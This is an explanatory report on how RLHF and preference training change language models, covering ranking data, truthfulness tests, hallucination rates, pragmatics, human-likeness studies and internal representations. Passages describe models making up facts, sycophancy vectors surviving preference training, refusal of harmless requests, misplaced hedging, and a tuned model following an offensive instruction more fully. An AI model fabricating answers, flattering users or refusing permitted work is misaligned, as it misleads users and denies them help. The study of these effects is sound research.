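The rankings contain very little information by the standards of language models. Nine outputs can be ordered in 9!, or 362,880, ways, so one ranking without ties conveys at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5, bits. Even if all 33,207 prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data had come with nine outputs, these rankings would fit into 77 kilobytes, about as much as 13,000 words of plain text. Allowing ties raises the limit to about 94 kilobytes, although OpenAI dropped tied pairs when it trained the reward model.

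The true amount must be lower. Some prompts had only four outputs, and a ranking of four conveys at most 4.6 bits. Part of most rankings was also predictable, such as gibberish coming last. Counting pairs makes the data look larger than it is. Nine outputs make 36 pairs, but a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data and did worse on pairs it had not seen. It did much better when they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

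Merrill and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on roughly 10 billion sentences. At 100 characters each, that is about a terabyte, or 13 million times as much as the rankings. Text is repetitive, but even compressed to a tenth of its size, it would be over a million times larger than the rankings. Preference data has grown since then, but not to that scale. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, which at one bit per pair can convey at most 125 kilobytes.

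These limits apply only to the raters' choices. The prompts and the outputs they compared contain far more text, and the example answers for supervised fine-tuning contain about 600,000 tokens. Still, 80 kilobytes could hold a list of the world's capitals but not an encyclopedia, so the rankings can have supplied at most a small fraction of the facts that InstructGPT can state.

A small amount of information can have a large effect if it is used to choose between things the model can already do. Saying which of two answers is better takes one bit, whether the answers are one word long or a thousand. The final round of training for the largest InstructGPT model also took little computation, less than 2% as much as the original training of GPT-3.

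### What example answers teach

Before people rank a chatbot's answers, they have normally already contributed to its training through supervised fine-tuning. In *Some remarks on Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who worked with Merrill on the 2021 theorem about learning from assertions, argues that this stage already goes beyond form. Goldberg accepts that a model trained only on text has no connection to anything outside it. But ChatGPT was also trained on instructions that people had written for the purpose, such as a request for a summary, followed by a text and its summary. The word "summarize" consistently appears there alongside the task it names. Goldberg argues that this adds "some level of grounding" and helps the model learn what a user who asks for a summary intends. This is Goldberg's answer to the objection that a model can't learn anything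 meaningful from form alone.

Goldberg argues that direct instruction is easier to learn from than the many summaries already on the web, just as a person learns what a dog is more easily from being told "this is a dog" than from overhearing people talk about dogs.

The argument works well for "summarize" and "translate". Summaries and translations are texts, so the training data contains both the word and the thing it names. Most nouns name things that are not text, such as coconuts or Canberra, and for these the examples contain only more words. Training also still uses the prediction loss, and Bender and Koller could fairly say that an instruction with its answer is more form. Goldberg admits that the reasoning is "hand-wavy".

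The essay also calls RLHF the least interesting of the three things that set ChatGPT apart, after instructions and computer code. But it describes RLHF as learning from two people who act out a conversation between a user and an AI, which would be another kind of example to imitate. InstructGPT's raters instead compared models' outputs, which gives a model something that examples can't.

### What judging the model's own answers adds

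One thing preference training adds to text prediction is negative feedback. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that examples provide only positive feedback. A careless or hostile teacher can mislead a student by leaving out the examples that matter. A student who learns about capitals from London, Paris, Tokyo and Cairo could conclude that a capital is always the country's largest city, because all four examples fit that rule. If the student can then propose Sydney as Australia's capital, an honest teacher has to reject the answer, which exposes the false rule. A model's wrong answers similarly show where its training has left it with the wrong rule, and raters can correct those answers only if they see them.

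Goldberg gives more weight to an argument Schulman made in a talk, about questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Schulman's examples. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has this information from its first training, it learns to answer questions with information it has. Now suppose the data includes a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model has never come across that film, it learns to produce a plausible title when it lacks the information.

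The person who writes the examples cannot avoid this by being careful, because they don't know what the model knows. Leaving out obscure facts would help only if the facts the writer considers obscure were the ones the model hadn't learned. Training the model on a better model's answers does not solve the problem either. Goldberg observes that the model will learn to assert things that only the better model knew, and may learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

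When people score a model's own answers, they don't need to know what the model knows. If it makes up the title of a film, the title will probably be wrong and get a low score. Over many questions, the model scores better by answering when it has the information and declining when it doesn't. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −3. An answer with probability p of being right then has an average score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The same rule therefore rewards every model for declining below 75% confidence, even though different models will decline different questions. A fixed set of example answers can't adjust to each model in this way. The rule works only if something inside the model tracks how likely it is to be right, which Schulman thinks is true at least for simple questions.

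Teaching a model to say "I don't know" requires both kinds of training. If the model never says it, raters can't reward it for doing so, which is the problem of the zero starting probability again. Schulman's solution is to include some expressions of uncertainty in the example answers, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use them. Goldberg warns that the model may learn to say "I don't know" too often, and that it is hard to choose a good score for that answer.

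Rankings make the choice harder because they do not supply scores like 1, 0 and −3. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better. If nearly all raters prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, the reward model learns that the preference is reliable, but not whether a wrong answer is bad enough to justify declining at 75% confidence, or at 30%.

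Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" seems too strong. One commenter objected that if fine-tuning changes the whole network, the *Solo* example might teach the model the title, as its first training would have done. Goldberg anticipates part of this objection, writing that memorizing single answers is harmless but that a model which generalizes from them will learn to make things up. But the same example is consistent with learning a fact and with learning a bad habit, and experiments are needed to determine which of these a network generalizes from. Another commenter pointed out that, in InstructGPT's evaluation, the models with only supervised fine-tuning made up less than those that also had RLHF. That comparison used tasks such as summarizing, where the facts are in the prompt, so it does not test the argument about questions that a model must answer from memory.

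## What preference training changes in a model's use of language

OpenAI tested InstructGPT as the base model GPT-3, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and after RLHF. These models are long out of date, but the tests are still useful because they separate the effect of the human rankings used in RLHF from the effect of the examples. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the leading models of 2026 because the companies don't release the base versions.

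### Answering a request instead of continuing it

Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to the largest model with only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time, so training on rankings improved the outputs beyond what training on example answers had achieved.

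The judges were the people whose rankings had trained the model, so the result might show only that it had learned their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of judges, who had produced no training data, and got similar results. Prompts written for earlier versions of InstructGPT might also have given the model an advantage, but it did about as well on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

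The small model's advantage was that it followed the instructions in the prompt. It can hardly have contained more knowledge than a model over a hundred times its size. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while the largest GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as a page of writing exercises might. Another prompt was a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, and GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, but they did not pick the best outputs.

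A test of toxic language gives less selective evidence. The models had to complete 5,000 sentences. In one version, the prompt told them to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and in another to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier then scored each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). These are the averages for the largest models:

| Stage | Told to be respectful | Told to be offensive |
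|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two instructions have opposite meanings, but they made little difference to GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed that. After RLHF, the gap between the two columns was almost four times as large as in GPT-3. The 6-billion-weight models showed the same pattern, and the smallest ones a weaker version of it. This result is bad for safety, since InstructGPT obeyed a harmful instruction more fully, but it is also good evidence that the rankings made the model's behaviour depend more on an instruction's content.

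### True answers and empty ones

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, so the test also measures how many answers are both true and informative.

The table shows these results, again for the largest models, alongside raters' checks for made-up facts. The checks covered tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the prompt. The results of these checks come from OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), and combine models of all sizes.

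| Stage | True | True and informative | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 27% | 8% |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | 71% | 69% | 17% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only two percentage points. Almost half of the true answers at that stage were uninformative. After RLHF, nearly all of the true answers were informative. Training on text prediction rewards a base model for repeating a common misconception, as in the goldfish example, whereas a rater who knows better will mark it down. These results are what one would expect if the raters' knowledge had reached the model, but they don't show whether the model learned new facts or only began to state what it already contained. The benefit also depended on model size, and the smallest InstructGPT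 gave slightly fewer true answers than a GPT-3 of the same size.

In the last column, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole improvement, and RLHF undid part of it. (Ouyang and colleagues report 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17%, which makes the reversal larger.) There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct evidence. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and a fuller answer may look more helpful even if some of its details are not in the source. The supervised fine-tuned models may also have written less. The researchers suspected them of giving very short or degenerate responses in the toxicity test, and a short summary has less room for invented details.

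RLHF made InstructGPT more truthful on some tasks and more likely to hallucinate on others.

The researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. GPT-3 and InstructGPT then gave true but uninformative answers about equally often, roughly a third of the time. Of the remaining answers, 73% of InstructGPT's were true, compared with 34% of GPT-3's. On this evidence, RLHF did not make the model more willing to decline when told to, but it did make the model more accurate when it answered. The result was fragile, though, and InstructGPT's overall share of true answers dropped from 82% to 61% when the prompt also included six example questions with answers.

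Raters can also teach a model to sound uncertain about things that are not in doubt. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that this habit came from their instructions, which had encouraged raters to reward humility. The misplaced hedging suggests that the model had learned to sound humble more than to recognize what it didn't know.

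### Admitting ignorance in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a current test of whether models admit ignorance. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer or gets only partly right.

The best models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Other published scores imply a rate of roughly 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

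A model with a high rate can still know a lot. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, but a lower overall score than Gemini 4 Carbon, 46 against 54. The overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 therefore failed to answer about 32 correctly, and gave wrong answers to about 22 of those. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and only 5 wrong. Someone might prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Gemini if they can't.

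A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The scoring rule is a milder version of the earlier one for teaching models to say "I don't know". A wrong answer loses one point instead of three, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence instead of 75%. If the reward treated a wrong answer the same as no answer, the model would learn to always guess.

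These differences can't be confidently attributed to RLHF, because the models also differ in base model, training text and size, and some of their post-training uses automatic checks instead of human judgments. No scores are available for their base versions. The figures do show that one model can answer more questions correctly than another yet admit ignorance less often when it lacks the answer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found on the older version of the test that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was less accurate, but its hallucination rate was 36%.

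### What people mean but do not say

People often leave listeners to infer what they mean. If one burglar asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other says, "I wore gloves," the first can infer that the answer is no. Linguists call this unstated message an implicature. Indirect requests work similarly. "Can you pass the salt?" is usually a request for the salt, although it is worded as a question about ability.

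Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models could interpret replies like the one about gloves as a yes or a no. Base models and models fine-tuned on dialogue or on collections of academic tasks did little better than guessing. Only models fine-tuned on individually written instructions did much better. Some of those models were trained with RLHF and others weren't, so their success can't be attributed to rankings in particular.

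Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested 22 models at different stages: base models, trained only to predict text, and models that had since gone through supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Each test item gave two plausible things a speaker might say next, with different intended meanings. The model had to infer the intended meaning and explain why someone would choose one remark over the other. Base models were already sensitive to these differences, and larger ones more so. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training each brought further gains.

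Human feedback is therefore unlikely to be the source of the ability, although it seems to strengthen it. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because a base model may understand an implicature and still fail to write the explanation that the test asks for. Part of the apparent improvement in understanding implied meaning could come from learning to answer in the form the test requires.

Preference-trained models can still misjudge what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and without a base model for comparison, we cannot tell which part of the training is at fault.

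### Asking what someone meant

When a request is unclear, a good listener asks about it. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) studied such questions and other ways people check that they understand each other, such as acknowledging what someone has said or asking a follow-up question. These are examples of what this report earlier called communicative grounding, as distinct from referential grounding.

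"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compares how often people and language models establish shared understanding by asking clarifying or follow-up questions or acknowledging what the other person said. Models wrote the next turn for one of the speakers in real conversations, including tutoring sessions and emotional support chats. They did these things roughly three-quarters less often than people did, and tended to respond as if they had already understood. Training on typical preference data made these behaviors rarer still.

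InstructGPT's training shows how preference training could discourage clarifying questions. Each reinforcement learning episode ended after the model answered one prompt and received its reward, so a question like "Do you mean the city or the state?" could never lead to a more useful answer. The raters' instruction to skip very unclear tasks also removed many of the prompts for which a question would have been the best reply. Developers could avoid both problems by having people rate whole conversations, so the finding applies to common ways of collecting preferences and need not hold for all human feedback.

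Preference training seems to make a model better at interpreting what people imply but less likely to check that interpretation with them. This complicates the idea that feedback brings a model closer to human communication. For Bender and Koller, communicating means trying to get something across to someone, and people who are trying to do so also check whether it has worked.

### "The dog with the cats are"

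Many English speakers make verb agreement errors in sentences such as "The dog with the cats is asleep". The subject, "dog", is singular, but the plural "cats" just before the verb makes people more likely to say "are". Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, used these errors to examine whether feedback makes a model's language more human.

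The researchers start from how children learn. Adults nod or smile at what a child says, and ask what the child meant when they don't understand. The researchers regard RLHF as an idealized form of this feedback, given to a learner that previously had only passive exposure to text. The analogy is loose because InstructGPT's raters never asked the model what it meant.

To test the idea, they gave two OpenAI models sentence fragments from an earlier experiment in which people had to choose between "is" and "are". The instructions were close to those the people had received. One model was davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and the other was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The nine types of fragment differed in whether each noun was singular or plural and in whether a phrase like "with the cats" or a clause like "who ate the cakes" followed the first noun. One type consisted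 of filler sentences.

The RLHF model had become worse at grammar, but mostly where people are also bad at it. Across the nine types, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy, while the base model's accuracy had a correlation of −0.04. For fragments like "The dog with the cats", the base model was right 97% of the time and the RLHF model 28%.

A correlation calculated from nine points is imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for 0.86 runs from about 0.46 to 0.97, and the interval for −0.04 runs from about −0.69 to 0.64. The difference between the models is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Each model also completed each sentence only once.

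A bigger problem is that the models differed in more than RLHF, which Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues describe as seemingly the main difference. OpenAI's documentation at the time placed text-davinci-003 in its GPT-3.5 series, which came from a later base model trained on both text and code. The two models therefore differed in their initial training and supervised fine-tuning as well as in RLHF, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these differences changed the errors.

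The prompt may also have affected the models differently, because it explained the task in words and base models are poor at following instructions. The base model did worst on fragments like "The dogs who ate the cake", which people find fairly easy. This is odd, since it handled "The dog with the cats" almost perfectly, and some of its errors may reflect confusion about the task.

The researchers suggest that raters may unconsciously favour answers with agreement errors, which would amplify a tendency already present in the text. This seems unlikely, because raters seldom see two answers that differ only in a verb, and those who notice a mistake would normally count it against the answer. The researchers present their results as preliminary, and the results are best treated as a reason to run the experiment on a base model and a preference-trained version of the same model.

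### Predicting 208,000 people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with far more data in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and tested how well language models predicted each response.

One experiment asked people to press E if a compound word existed in English and R if it did not. A participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but pressed R for "seaplane", which does exist. To predict this person well, a model has to assign some probability to the mistake. The researchers scored predictions of the person's key presses with the same kind of loss that trains a base model. A model that gave the wrong key a 20% chance would have a loss of 1.6 on "seaplane", while one that gave it a 2% chance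 would have a loss of 3.9.

One study compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison, but the average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations of the loss for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. The gap has been growing, however. For instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models also got better at predicting people.

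Overconfidence cannot fully explain the post-trained models' poor results, because Binz and colleagues found that the models' top guesses were also correct less often. Earlier sections showed how RLHF can turn a majority preference into near certainty, and a model that is too certain will do badly on a measure like this even if its top guess is right. But sharpening the probabilities would leave each top guess unchanged, so the training had also changed which responses the models expected.

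Psycholinguistics and reasoning had the largest losses. The psycholinguistic experiments included judgments of grammaticality and several studies of implicature, but the researchers don't report results for each study. The losses in psycholinguistics fit poorly with the result on "is" and "are", as does earlier work they cite in which base models predicted people's reading times better than instruction-tuned models did.

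The experiment does not isolate preference training, because instruction tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning, and reasoning models learn largely from automatic checks of their answers. It also does not show that all further training makes models less human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned to predict participants' responses in some of these experiments, and it improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen. The effect of further training seems to depend on what the model is trained to do.

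### Bargains, bluffs and retaliation

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows most clearly when post-training helps and when it hurts. It compares 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers, on 10,050 decisions that people made in games.

In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money, which loses value each round. In another, a seller who may be lying recommends a product 20 times, and the buyer decides each time whether to believe the recommendation. People also negotiated a price and played two classic games for ten rounds, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. At each decision, the researchers gave each model the history of the game and read off the probabilities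 of options such as "accept" and "reject". They counted the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions as the better predictor.

Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. The researchers had excluded cases in which either model put too little probability on the available options, or neither predicted people even moderately well. To check whether the prompt format could explain the result, they also gave both models the same format. The base models won by 5 to 1 with plain text and by slightly more with the post-trained model's chat format. Telling the models to play selfishly made almost no difference.

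Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, so the results are weaker evidence than 235 independent comparisons would be. But base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

The result reversed for games that people played only once. On 2,416 such games, post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14. They also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries, where there is no opponent. One might put this down to differences between the datasets, but the same reversal appeared within the longer games:

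| Game | First round, base : post-trained | Later rounds, base : post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |

The players and rules are the same in both columns, but after the first round the players have a history. A buyer who has caught the seller lying stops trusting the recommendations, and a player who has received an insulting offer may turn down the next one out of spite. Post-trained models were worse at predicting what people do after such events. A simple loss of knowledge about human behaviour doesn't explain this, because it should have made the models worse at predicting the first round too.

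Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a normative model of how people should act from a descriptive model of how they do act. Raters approve of fair and cooperative answers, so post-training moves a language model towards conduct that people endorse and away from bluffing and retaliation, which people practise but might not recommend.

The games that people played only once provide some evidence for this. Economists usually predict that players in such games will choose a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices followed that prediction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions also followed it more closely than the base models' did, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.28 respectively.

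However, this evidence supports only part of the explanation, because the researchers use "normative" for two kinds of answer that are good rather than typical: those that game theory prescribes and those that raters approve of. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater who values cooperation would be unlikely to endorse. A model that moves towards equilibrium is giving more textbook answers, but not necessarily ones that raters would approve of. The researchers point out that one-shot games are common in textbooks, so post-training may have reinforced textbook answers without teaching the model anything about approval.

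### Good answers and typical answers

This account reconciles the two large studies. Someone who asks a chatbot whether "seaplane" is a word wants the right answer, and a rater will prefer it, but a psychologist predicting what participants will press needs the probability that they get it wrong. Training that rewards right answers is likely to make a model worse at estimating that probability unless the model keeps the two tasks separate. The same training can improve predictions of behaviour when most people do what the norm recommends, as in the first round of a negotiation.

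The difference between approval and behaviour can't explain the results on "is" and "are". "The dog with the cats are" is a bad answer, and the model usually got this right before. If RLHF caused the change, it moved the model away from the norm. The differences between the two OpenAI models are a more likely cause.

The correlation of 0.86 does not contradict the larger studies, because they measured human-likeness differently. Suppose people answer three types of question correctly 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. One model gives the right answers probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 95%, which have a correlation of 0.99 with people's accuracy. A second model gives every right answer 75%, so its probabilities don't distinguish the types. The average loss on people's actual responses is 0.95 for the first model and 0.54 for the second, because the first gives ordinary human mistakes very low probabilities.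 The first model is therefore more human-like by the agreement study's measure, while the second is more human-like by the measure Binz and colleagues used.

Shapira and colleagues advise using a base model to simulate voters or customers who will react to one another over time. With a preference-trained model, the simulated public may behave better than the real one.

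## Whether preference training teaches or selects

InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness could mean that raters taught it new facts or that they got it to state what it had already learned from text. Many researchers lean towards the second explanation, and much of the evidence supports it, although most of that evidence comes from training that mixes preferences with other methods.

### What it means to select

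On the selection view, preference training changes only how often a model produces outputs it could already produce. The formula for the best result under a KL penalty fits this view, because it multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues similarly suggested that feedback amplified agreement errors already present in the text.

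Taken literally, the view that preference training only selects answers the base model could already produce rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero. So does a program that picks tokens at random. The view is interesting only if good answers were already common enough that someone who sampled a few dozen answers from the base model would expect to find one.

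Even if preference training only selects among answers the base model could already give, selecting is an ability. A base model that gives the right answer once in 64 attempts is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. A trained model that gives the right answer on the first attempt, to questions no rater ever saw, must be responding to something that distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

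Selection can also give a model new information. Suppose the Australian government moved to Sydney after a model's developers had collected its training text. The base model can already produce both "Canberra" and "Sydney", so a rater who prefers "Sydney" changes only the odds between them, but the trained model gains a fact that its text did not contain. Preference training can therefore teach by selecting, and it is more useful to ask whether the information that determines the model's choice comes from the raters' verdicts or from the text.

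Repeated rounds of training can also make very rare answers common. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and its reward is 2 higher than that of every alternative. With β = 1, one round of RLHF multiplies its odds by 7.4. If each new round's KL penalty is measured from the previous round's model, seven rounds multiply the odds by about 1.2 million, and the answer becomes more likely than not.

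RLHF learns from answers the model actually gives, so it has difficulty teaching an answer the model almost never produces. Suppose an answer takes six steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. The full answer then has only a 3% chance of appearing among 30,000 samples. But training on easier problems could improve each step separately. Once the model gets each step right nine times in ten, it completes all six 53% of the time.

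### A thousand examples

The selection view became popular in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities from text prediction, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach the format. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, in 65%.

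The examples were few but long, totaling about 750,000 tokens, roughly as much text as InstructGPT's example answers. The evaluation also measured only which answers people liked.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how misleading that measure can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems, then tested both on school maths. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the problems right and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time and the maths copy's less than 1% of the time.

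Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. This is good evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough. It is weaker evidence that the extra examples taught new reasoning, since the model may have been learning to use its existing abilities more reliably, as they also acknowledge. Neither experiment included preference training.

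### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of post-training token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained with RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base version the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model chose next. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the two models mostly agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. The chat model's choices that the base model ranked low were often words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

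They then gave base models a prompt containing three answers in a chatbot's style, a method they called URIAL. With strong base models, this worked about as well as post-training, or better.

The token counts make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was given the chat model's answer up to each token, and continuing from "Thank you for asking! The" is easier than starting well. Most tokens in any fluent sentence are easy to predict, and two models could agree on every word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" except the last. If 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three, a 200-token answer contains about 16 of them, and any one could change what follows. Two other chat models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, showed similar shifts, so the pattern is not specific to preference training.

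Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used a more informative test in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They took the base Llama-2 models and trained only the last layer, which turns the network's vectors into next-token probabilities, to imitate the chat versions. The rest of the network kept the weights it had learned from text prediction.

| Test | Size | Base model | New last layer | Chat model |
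|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School maths | 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On TruthfulQA, where InstructGPT had also improved greatly, the new layer achieved most of the chat model's gain. This suggests that the base model's vectors already contained much of what it needed to avoid common misconceptions. But the layer has over 100 million weights, so it could have learned some facts itself. In maths, the model with the new layer laid out its working like the chat model but still made mistakes, such as adding a bakery bill of $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

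*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) supports the view that preference training selects rather than teaches. Given examples and rough hints about content, base models could write answers as similar to a tuned model's as tuned models' answers are to each other. But a person who writes such a hint has already selected some of the answer's content.

### How much information it takes

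Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a quantity:

C(task at performance δ | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches δ when it can use the model's weights

Under the hypothesis, a base model makes this length small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs built from prompts, compressed training examples or small adjustments to the weights. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the base version of Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths. Without such a program, none of the base models they tested scored above 30%.

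Little arithmetic fits into 545 bytes, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the base model. InstructGPT's rankings could carry more than a hundred times as much information. But a small amount of information can still be new, as in the 38-byte sentence "The capital of Australia is now Sydney".

The definition also addresses part of the criticism from Raghavendra and colleagues, because it allows the required information to grow with the target. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while 10,000 bits brought the post-trained version close to its own best. Post-training seems to have greatly reduced the information needed to reach existing performance, although the post-training data included training problems for the same test.

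### What changes inside the model

If preference training selects true answers, the base model should already distinguish true statements from false ones. Several studies have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the two. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how text prediction could produce such a direction. If falsehoods tend to appear together, a model that recognizes one can better predict the next. For example, after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, "the Earth is flat" becomes more likely.

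Small networks trained on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 batches. Their activity began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500. In Llama-3-8B, as the theory predicts, the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones.

"True" here means only that a statement agrees with most of the training text. In the goldfish example, such a direction could put "three seconds" on the true side. A rater who prefers "months" would then supply information that the direction lacks, although the model may have already learned that biologists write "months".

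The direction for truth survives later training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted a probe for truth to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the post-trained version. On all six test sets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe fitted to the post-trained model. They also copied internal activity from a run on "The city of Paris is in France" into a run on "The city of Seattle is in France", to see where it changed the model's verdict from false to true. Those places were almost the same in both versions. Copying activity from the base model into the post-trained model also changed the verdict, but copying in the other direction often failed, so later training had added some representations.

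The refusal direction changed much more. When Du and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction to the post-trained model, the post-trained model refused 8% of harmless requests. Adding its own direction made it refuse all of them, and adding the direction from the model that had only supervised fine-tuning made it refuse 98%. Training on example answers had therefore formed most of the new direction before any preference training.

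Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested OLMo-3-7B after each training stage, which gives more evidence about what preference training changes. They had the model continue descriptions of a malicious character and a harmless one, and used the difference in its average activations as a vector for "evil". Adding this vector to the model's activations makes its outputs more malicious. They made similar vectors for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable vectors first appeared after 0.22% of the base model's training, and vectors from early in that training could still steer the finished chat model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The next stage, preference training with DPO, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, but both still worked. Preference training seems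 to have reduced these traits without removing them.

Earlier work on toxic language found something similar. According to Du and colleagues, Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO kept the vectors that promote toxic text but made many small changes that bypassed them.

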